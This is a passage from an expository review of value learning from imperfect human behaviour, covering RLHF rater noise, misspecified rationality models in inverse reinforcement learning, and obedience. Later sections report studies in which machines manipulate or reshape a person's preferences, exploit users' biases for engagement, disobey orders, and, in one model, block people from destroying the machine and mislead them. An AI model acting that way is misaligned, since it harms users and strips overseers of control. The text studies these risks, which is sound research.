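Some raters may have no preference to infer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, 20 per cent of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

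In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Leaving them out changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise. The scale could explain part of the link, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also haven't tested whether leaving out the less consistent raters produces a better reward model.

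They consider the objection that a richer noise model, such as one with separate settings for each rater, could account for all this. They answer that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard a rating from someone with no opinion, but should rewrite the question if the rating depends on how the rater understood it. Consistency checks won't always distinguish these cases. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent, and they may disagree about an answer even if they want the same things from it.

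## Checking how far a wrong model misleads

Every rationality model simplifies how people choose, so an observer needs to know how badly the model's errors could distort the goals he infers. He should first check whether he could identify those goals from his data even if the model were exactly right.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a person faces two situations and has two actions in each. Her policy then contains two numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each situation. Rawat and Rust compare this with the number of unknowns behind the policy. With $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions, a policy contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers, while the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about what her actions lead to contain

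$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|.$$

Here the unknowns are one discount factor, two rewards and eight beliefs, so the observer has to work out eleven numbers from two. This count is rough, because it takes one reward in each situation as known and includes all eight beliefs, which are probabilities in pairs that add up to 1. Counting only one of each pair still leaves seven unknowns. Watching her for longer measures the two numbers more precisely but does not add a third.

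Economists close the gap by adding assumptions. Under "rational expectations", a person's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the economist can estimate from data, so the eight beliefs are no longer unknown. If he also assumes a discount factor, only the two rewards remain unknown, and the two numbers in the policy determine them. This works only if he actually knows the reward for one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets a reward of zero from then on. Economists also often assume that rewards follow a formula with only a few unknown numbers. Sometimes they take the rewards as known and infer the beliefs instead. For example, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game, and used the players' choice of serves to infer how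 likely the players thought each serve was to succeed.

A good fit doesn't show that these restrictions are true. Rawat and Rust point out that one reward function always fits perfectly, the one that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. At β = 1 the value of being in a situation is then

$$\ln \sum_a e^{\ln \pi(a\mid s)} = \ln 1 = 0.$$

Every situation is worth the same to her, so the future makes no difference, and the model predicts each action at exactly the frequency the observer saw. This is close to the degenerate decomposition in which she wants to do whatever she does.

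More varied data can replace some of the assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two environments identifies her rewards up to a constant, if her actions have sufficiently different effects in each. The proof assumes the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that when the planner is also unknown, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to identify the rewards.

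### How much error a model tolerates

A slight error in the rationality model might cause only a slight error in the inferred goals, or it might cause a large one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that if slight errors do have large effects, misspecification may be practically insurmountable, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour.

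Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that makes this precise. Suppose the observer assumes the planner $f$, while the person really uses a different planner, $g$. If her true reward function is $R$, he sees the policy $g(R)$ and settles on some reward function $R'$ for which

$$f(R') = g(R).$$

His model is robust to this mistake if, for every $R$, every such $R'$ is equivalent to $R$. The definition also requires that the model would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that the observer never sees behaviour his model rules out. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The weaker sense is enough for a helper who can carry out the best policy, but one who has to choose between imperfect options needs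 the whole ranking to match.

The assumption of perfect rationality is not robust to any misspecification. An observer who makes it takes whatever the person does to be best, so if the person does something that isn't best, the observer infers a goal with the wrong best policies.

The Boltzmann model does much better. It correctly identifies the best policies when the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. It recovers the whole ranking of policies only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula, but then any positive β works, because a wrong β only rescales the rewards. These results assume unlimited data from a person whose β is the same in every situation. With only a few observations, β can matter a great deal, as Ghosal and colleagues found.

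None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor. The proof uses potential shaping, which moves reward between the present and the future without changing which policies are better, as in the earlier example of the trip to the seaside. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted changes along any path, they cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting point. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount.

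Suppose a woman with a monthly discount factor of 0.90 can take out a loan and repay it a month later. Not borrowing is worth 0 to her, while borrowing might be worth 1 and repaying 0. Let $\Phi$ be 1,000 when she is in debt and 0 otherwise. This adds 900 to the reward for borrowing and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for repaying, which gives the second row of this table.

| Reward for borrowing | Reward for repaying | Value of the loan at 0.90 | Value of the loan at 0.91 |
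|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |
| −909 | 1,000 | −9 | 1 |

A woman with the rewards in the second row borrows exactly as often as one with the rewards in the first if both have a discount factor of 0.90. Suppose her true rewards are those in the second row, but the observer thinks her discount factor is 0.91. The first row fits her behaviour, so he may conclude that loans are good for her. But at 0.91 her true rewards make the loan worth −9. Giving advice at 0.90 instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the third row also fits her behaviour if her discount factor is 0.91, and at 0.90 it would lead him to advise against a loan that is worth 1 to her. The gap of 10 is the error in the discount factor, 0.01, multiplied by 1,000. However small the error is, a large enough $\Phi$ makes the gap as large as we like.

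In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, a helper who follows the wrong reward function is guaranteed to cause little regret, relative to what is at stake. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds whenever the person's actions affect what happens next and the model's predictions stay the same under potential shaping, as they do for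 perfect rationality and the Boltzmann model.

They prove the same for errors about the dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Suppose a bus arrives early half the time and late half the time. A passenger who values arriving early at 10 and arriving late at −8 gets 1 on average. A passenger with those two values swapped also gets 1, so the two take the bus equally often. An observer who thinks the bus is early 60 per cent of the time would calculate an average of 2.8 for the first passenger and −0.8 for the second, but he can't tell from their behaviour which of them he is watching.

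Even a tiny error in measuring behaviour can reverse an inferred preference. For example, a person who only slightly prefers tea to coffee chooses each about half the time, so a small error in the recorded frequencies can make her appear to prefer coffee. Skalse and Abate show that this problem remains even when all reward functions are required to have the same overall size.

### What the worst case leaves open

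A single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail this definition, so the results don't show how often a small error in the model leads to a large error in the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and point out that the negative results may no longer hold if the observer can rule out some reward functions beforehand. For instance, if the observer knows that only one step carries any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

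The observer can rule out reward functions without being certain that they are wrong. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the true reward function belongs to some limited set, and he always picks a function from that set if one fits. If his model is robust within the set, he will be nearly right at least 95 per cent of the time.

Many important decisions are milder versions of the loan, which may look contrived because the woman gains and loses about a thousand times as much as it is worth to her overall. People who study, save for a pension or take out a mortgage accept a large loss now for a large gain later, or the reverse, and the difference between the two can be small. Observers are also least sure of the discount factor in these decisions. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

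### Do better models lead to better goals?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also begin *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* with a negative result, which applies when a person chooses from a continuous range, such as the settings of a thermostat. For any set of observations, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the observer's model, but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong.

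For example, suppose an observer sees someone set the thermostat to 20.137 degrees, and suppose that people who like the cold, and only they, are strongly attracted to that exact number. The attraction covers such a narrow range of temperatures that it hardly changes their behaviour overall, so a model that leaves it out is still very accurate. But an observer using that model will infer from the setting that the person likes warmth, when it is strong evidence that they like the cold. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the example is constructed by placing the quirk at exactly the setting the observer happened to see.

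They then prove a positive result. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true rewards and $\tilde\theta$ the observer's estimate of them. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side measures how far the model's predictions, $\tilde\pi$, are from the person's real behaviour, $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations she gets into. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound on the error in the rewards. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour singles out one reward function more sharply. The main condition, log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better won't make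 her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

The bound also covers a wrong discount factor. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out pairs like the first two rows of the loan table. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions with similar parameters can rank all policies in opposite orders.

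The bound can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 7.3 between the model and the person. That is about five times the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that expects her to choose among the four at random. So the experiments are better evidence than the bound is that small errors do little harm.

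In three small grid worlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal past patches of lava or settle for a nearer stopping point worth 1. The observer had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some of the people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the observer's model of the person, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad, whose location the observer had to infer.

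Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version of the game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The more of the human policy a model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the pad.

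This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, so the observer could not trade a reward now against a cost later, as it could in the loan example. The models of the ten players also improved in an unusually helpful way, because each contained more of the correct answer than the one before. A psychologist who adds one bias to a model but leaves out three others can't be sure that the new model will mislead less.

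### Options she never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Her purchase is no evidence about these preferences, since she would have bought the only bag she noticed whatever her preferences were. But under the Boltzmann model, each further purchase makes the robot more confident in its conclusion, just as a repeated mistake does.

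Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths across a grid with lava in it. Each person chose the best path from her own list, while the robot assumed she had chosen from a different one. Regret here is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, so it is negative if the mistake helps.

| Was the best path on her list? | The robot's list compared with hers | Average regret |
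|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often had no effect on what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because a few cases had very large regret, up to 24.7. In such cases, the path the person chose was the worst on the robot's list. For example, if both of her paths cross a lot of lava, she picks the one with slightly less. A robot that wrongly assumes she could have taken shorter, safer paths concludes that she likes long walks and lava, when she actually dislikes both.

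The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one kind of mistake into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same path from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely in either order.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers give the robot a long list when in doubt. That is good advice if people can usually see their best option, but the shopper missed the bag that was her best option, and the robot misjudged her because its list was too long. They drew most of the lists at random, so the averages don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs among real people. In one test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.67.

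### Doing a task or teaching it

People may act differently if they know that a robot is learning from them. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches a woman to find out whether it may walk on the grass. When walking on the grass is allowed, she uses the grass and the pavement equally often if she is just walking somewhere, but if she is teaching the robot, she always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

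Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees her on the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to one third. If that assumption is wrong, the robot ends up less confident than it could be. If it instead assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and if that is wrong, it may never use grass that she was happy for it to use.

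Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where a person and a robot share the same goal, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching does no better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't. A robot that assumes no teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because a teacher chooses actions that help it learn. With someone who isn't teaching, it does at least as well as a robot that assumes teaching, because its assumption is correct.

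Milli and Dragan tested this on data from sixty people who had crossed grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. One group earned money only for their own points, and the other also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch them. As expected, wrongly assuming teaching did more harm than wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour. But the literal robot, which assumes ordinary behaviour, did better even with the people who were trying to teach, although the model of teaching came from cognitive science and predicted their behaviour fairly well. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was because people differ in how much they teach. However, estimating how much each person taught made no difference, and some models that predicted people's behaviour better led to worse inferences about their goals.

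For example, suppose a woman takes the obvious path 90 per cent of the time whatever her goal. Otherwise she detours left if she wants A and right if she wants B. One model gives the obvious path a probability of 90 per cent, a detour to the side she would actually take 4 per cent, and a detour to the other side 6 per cent. A second model gives them 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The first model gives what she does an average probability (geometric mean) of 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the second. But whenever she makes a detour, the first model points to the wrong goal and the second to the right one.

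### Tests beyond prediction

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person spends 99 days on a dull task to reach a goal on day 100. A wrong model assumes she enjoys the task and, every day including day 100, gives a 99 per cent probability that she will do it again. To fit the whole record equally well, a model with the correct goal must give her actual action a probability of at least 94.6 per cent each day. If the record stops before day 100, the correct model needs 99 per cent. They point out that records often stop early, because internet companies have many short records of different people and few long records of one person. A website may record that a student reads course notes every evening but not that she later takes the exam. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, which in the 100-day example is the one for day 100. To know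 which predictions those are, the observer must already have some idea of what the goal might be.

Researchers can test the method without relying on prediction by simulating people with known goals or by giving real participants a goal. They can then compare the true goal with the inferred one, and measure the regret of acting on the inferred one. Chan and colleagues used simulated people to compare right and wrong models of a bias. Simulated people, however, make only the mistakes that the researchers thought of.

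Predictions are more informative when something in the environment has changed. If the woman with the loan can repay after two months instead of one, the loan is still worth 1 to her under the rewards in the first row of the table. Under those in the second row it is worth

$$901 - 0.90^2 \times 1{,}000 = 91,$$

so she would become much keener to borrow. Rawat and Rust describe a similar test on a simulated four-legged robot. When researchers disabled two of its legs, a program that had learned to imitate walking failed completely. A program that had learned a reward function separately from the effects of the robot's movements worked out how to crawl. Such tests can expose a reward function that depends on the old surroundings. They can't separate a wish from a mistake that the person repeats everywhere.

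An observer can also fit several plausible models and compare the goals they imply. While Alice was still putting off her task, Steinhardt and Evans's two models led to different conclusions about whether she cared about it, so the answer depended on an assumption about how she discounts. The same check works for a single uncertain number. The woman's adviser could repeat his calculation with every discount factor he considers plausible, and with every reward function that fits.

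Sometimes the answer he needs stays the same throughout. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some predictions about new policies are the same for every reward function that fits the data. But in the loan example, the answer changes between 0.90 and 0.91, so he would need better evidence about how she discounts before advising her.

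## Acting when goals and mistakes cannot be separated

A helper may have to act before better evidence arrives. The salad-eater needs dinner tonight, and two explanations of her behaviour have passed every check. One is that she wants cake at night, and the other is that she wants salad but lacks the self-control to choose it.

### Copying the person

The helper can serve cake, which is what she would have taken, without any view about her goals. The framework in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows why, by measuring how much a choice loses under each reward function that fits the evidence. If the aim is imitation, the loss is the gap between the value of her policy and the value of the helper's, so a perfect copy loses nothing under any reward function. If the aim is to do as well as possible for her, the loss is regret,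 and a perfect copy has as much regret as she does. At dinner, that regret is 0 if she wants cake and 2 if she is weak at night.

An imitator still assumes that the person it copies performs well enough. It also has nothing to copy when it can do things that the person can't. To do better than the person, it would need a model of their mistakes, as Christiano points out.

### Staying in narrow tasks

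Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes of learning what a person wants. An ambitious system learns her preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. A narrow system learns the smaller goals she is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment. Trying to make an appointment has few plausible interpretations, and most of them require the same help.

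In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think a single reward function is reasonable for tasks like buying groceries, planning a journey or solving mathematics homework. People doing these tasks usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort. But a reward function learned in one such context is unlikely to work in another.

This approach avoids a general theory of human error, but the helper has to identify which tasks are narrow. Grocery shopping may not be one for the salad-eater, because her usual order includes cake. A program that repeats the order treats the cake as something she wants rather than a mistake.

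### Choosing what to ask

The helper could also ask her. *Asking Smarter Questions* tests a way to choose questions for someone who has already shown a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She can't attend to everything at once, so she may keep the mug well away from a laptop but neglect how close it passes to people. The robot looks for features her demonstrations handled poorly, and a language model identifies features that don't matter to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people and assumes the apple is irrelevant.

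It then picks the pair of paths for which her preference should tell it most. If $w$ stands for what she wants and $q$ for her answer, the expected gain in information is

$$I(w;q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(q \mid w)\bigr],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two goals are equally likely and predict opposite answers. The gain is 1 bit if she never makes a mistake, but only 0.16 bits if she answers correctly 73 per cent of the time. If both goals predict the same answer, the gain is zero. The robot therefore tends to show her paths that differ in how close they come to people.

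In simulations, this method earned 13 per cent more reward after five questions than the standard way of choosing them, and 11 per cent more after ten. The researchers also tried telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. In a study with twelve participants, the revised starting beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. But the researchers told the participants what to want and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test what happens when that list is wrong.

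The explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who attends only to the distance from people reveals nothing about how to balance it against the distance from the laptop. One study participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

The salad-eater's helper could ask her at noon what she wants for dinner. If he assumes that her answers at noon express what she wants, and she says "salad", he can conclude that she wants salad. Without some such assumption, her answer is only more behaviour for him to interpret.

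### Acting well under every surviving goal

Instead of choosing between the readings, the helper can look for a dinner that is tolerable on both. Lazzati and Metelli propose the choice $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss,

$$\min_x \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}} L(R, x),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the evidence and $L$ is the loss. Suppose the kitchen also has fruit, worth 0.6 to her on either reading. Cake and salad each risk a regret of 2 and tossing a coin between them gives an expected regret of 1, but fruit limits the regret to 0.4. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the same rule to leave parts of a reward function unexplored. If the worst-case regret is 0.4, learning more about her tastes can't improve tonight's dinner by more than 0.4, so the helper may decide to stop asking.

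This rule needs no probabilities, but the set $\mathcal{F}$ depends on the rationality model. Lazzati and Metelli list different sets for the same demonstrations, depending on whether the person is assumed to act perfectly, act with noise or fall short of the best by at most a fixed amount. The more error the helper allows for, the more goals remain. If he also considers it possible that she wants salad and hates fruit, at −1, the worst-case regret from fruit rises from 0.4 to 2. If he allows every planner, the half-maximal regret bound applies again. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* finds that even the prospect of being told her true goals later often does little to reduce worst-case regret.

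He could instead look for an option that is better than the others under every goal not yet ruled out, but this often leaves options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does.

A helper who has a probability for each candidate reward function can maximise expected reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that this is equivalent to treating their average as the true reward function, so uncertainty alone never makes him cautious. Suppose a plain salad is worth 0.4 to the woman he is helping. With nuts, it is worth 1 if she likes them (95 per cent likely) and −10 if she is allergic (5 per cent). The average with nuts is 0.45, so he adds them. *Inverse Reward Design* recommends penalising plans whose value varies widely between the candidate reward functions. This caution lowers her expected reward if his probabilities and values are right, so the best reason for it is that they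 may be wrong.

### Obeying an imperfect person

A direct order might seem to settle what to do, but people give mistaken orders too. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and can either follow it or do something else. The person knows her reward function and the robot has to infer it from her orders. They define the advantage of autonomy as

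$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(\text{what the robot does}) - R(\text{what she ordered})\bigr].$$

If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its average estimate of her reward function never makes $\Delta$ negative. The robot can always obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

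But the robot's model may be wrong. Suppose a woman usually orders coffee but sometimes orders tea. A robot that always brings coffee serves her better than an obedient one if she orders tea only by mistake, but worse if she orders it because her throat is sore. Her orders can be the same in both cases, as with the two readings of Boltzmann noise.

The sore throat is what Milli and colleagues call a missing feature. In their simulations, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, but it still eventually gained the full advantage. They therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. A wrong β does no harm to a robot that picks the reward function under which her orders are most probable. But it can mislead the robot that would be best with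 a correct model, because it changes how much weight that robot gives to its starting beliefs.

Missing features can also lead to an order that no preference in the robot's model can explain. Suppose a robot assumes that the value of a coffee either rises or falls steadily with the size of the cup. A medium cup is then never the best choice, so the robot won't bring one however often she orders it. Milli and colleagues use such orders to test for missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed that order if it had seen no others. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. The test would detect the medium cup problem but not the sore throat, because a single order for tea is always consistent with preferring tea.

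Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now. An obedient robot needs no model of a person's mistakes, but its designer assumes that bad orders are less dangerous than a bad model. That is not always true, and Milli and colleagues themselves think a self-driving car should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual control.

### Changing the person

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by this argument, a machine that can gain by overruling an imperfect person may gain more by changing how she behaves.

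The model has two branches. On the first, the machine leaves a person alone and she pursues her reward function, $R$. On the second, the machine changes her, by means ranging from propaganda to brain surgery, so that she perfectly pursues another reward function, $R^a$, that the machine has picked. Her policy covers both branches and can be decomposed into a planner and a reward function in more than one way. She may still want $R$ on the second branch, where the machine has overridden her planner. Or she may be rational on both branches and want $R$ on the first and $R^a$ on the second.

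Suppose the machine gives the second interpretation a small probability, $\varepsilon$, and that she pursues $R$ perfectly when left alone. Leaving her alone is then worth $V^*_R$, the most that anyone can get under $R$. Changing her is worth

$$\varepsilon\,V^*_{R^a} + (1-\varepsilon)\,V_R(\pi^a),$$

where $V_R(\pi^a)$ is the value of her new behaviour by her original standard. The machine can choose an $R^a$ that is very easy to satisfy. Say that a novelist can get at most 10 from writing, while someone who wanted only to hum could get 100. If humming all day would reduce what she gets from writing to 9.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, changing her is worth

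$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 \approx 10.4,$$

which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous reward outweighs a tiny probability.

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero removes this incentive, but the machine still has an incentive to change her. If she writes imperfectly and gets only 7, the machine can raise this to 10 by making her pursue her own goal perfectly.

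Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her policy has high regret by her reward function. This separates informative advertisements from manipulative ones, but only for an observer who already knows her reward function. If she is interpreted as wanting $R^a$ after the change, she has no regret. The definition also lacks a neutral baseline, so a machine that fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. A designer who wants a machine to respect these has to add them as separate values.

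### Exploiting mistakes

A machine can also profit from people's mistakes as they are. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a program that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five features of a video concern what users enjoy, and five are tricks such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user finishes it is

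$$e^{-d_R^2 - d_p^2},$$

where $d_R$ is the distance between the video and her preferences, and $d_p$ the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Watching is worth $10 - 100\,d_R^2$ to her, compared with 0 for doing something else. The tricks therefore keep her watching without giving her anything.

A program that knew users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, but left them with an average reward of −2.4. When a program always picked the video a user would like best, users finished only 46 per cent, but their average reward was about +3. Programs that started with only users' preferences did the least harm at first, and those that started with only their weaknesses did the most. As these programs learned the rest from what users watched, the average reward approached −2.4 under all of them.

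Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. They warn that a system with another aim can use any detailed model of human bias for manipulation. But the simulation suggests that the aim matters more than the knowledge. The program that began with information about only users' preferences still ended up harming them, because it earned points for finished videos. Learning values directly also requires a way to recognise them, so it doesn't remove the need for a normative assumption.

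### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and are agreed on by the people the systems affect, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. In their view, much training on human ratings already works this way. Raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it.

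A helper can sometimes decide what to do based on their role, without separating a person's goals from her mistakes. If the salad-eater orders cake, a waiter brings it, whether or not the order is a lapse. A dietitian she has hired to help her keep her resolutions serves salad. Each needs a view about what his job requires, and the dietitian also relies on her having hired him.

A general-purpose assistant has no such specific job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good one admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and refuses to harm others. It also recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate her. To apply this at dinner, the assistant has to decide, without evidence that settles the question, whether her request for cake conflicts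 with her values or expresses them.

They accept that assistants would still have to learn each user's preferences, and recommend using models of limited human reasoning to do this. Role standards therefore don't make a rationality model unnecessary, but they replace some hidden assumptions about what a person really wants with explicit rules that people can argue about.

### Keeping people's options open

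Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a machine that forms no beliefs about what anyone actually wants. It tries to preserve and increase people's power to achieve whatever they might want. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the probability that a person would achieve it, reduced if it takes longer. Her power, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

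$\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable achievement counts for more. With the suggested value, $\zeta = 2$, four goals she would each achieve half the time count as much as one she is certain to achieve. The machine then combines everyone's power over time, giving more weight to people who have little power.

To calculate $C_g$, the machine needs a planner, which is a model of what she would do if $g$ were her goal. Suppose salad and cake are both on the table, and ignore other goals and delays. If she would take whichever she wanted, she has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit of power, and a lock on the cake would add nothing. If she would take cake even when she wanted salad, she has $\log_2(0+1) = 0$ bits. The machine could then restore the missing bit by letting her decide at noon whether to lock the cake away, if she chooses well at noon. The machine doesn't have to know which dinner she wants,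 but whether it offers the lock depends on whether she would take cake at night when she wanted salad.

The same dependence appears in Heitzig and Potham's own examples. When the machine chooses how many options to offer a person who follows the Boltzmann model, the best number is about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. With $\zeta = 2$, this gives six options at β = 2 and nineteen at β = 3. In another example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the machine asks her to confirm once before it obeys.

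These results come from simple mathematical models, which also predict some less welcome behaviour. The machine would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently remove the power it gives them. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help them achieve their goals.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the settings for reliability, inequality and risk are normative. The model of how people pursue their goals also needs a normative assumption, because we cannot tell from observed behaviour what someone would do with a different goal. They warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, which would lead the machine to overestimate how much power people have.
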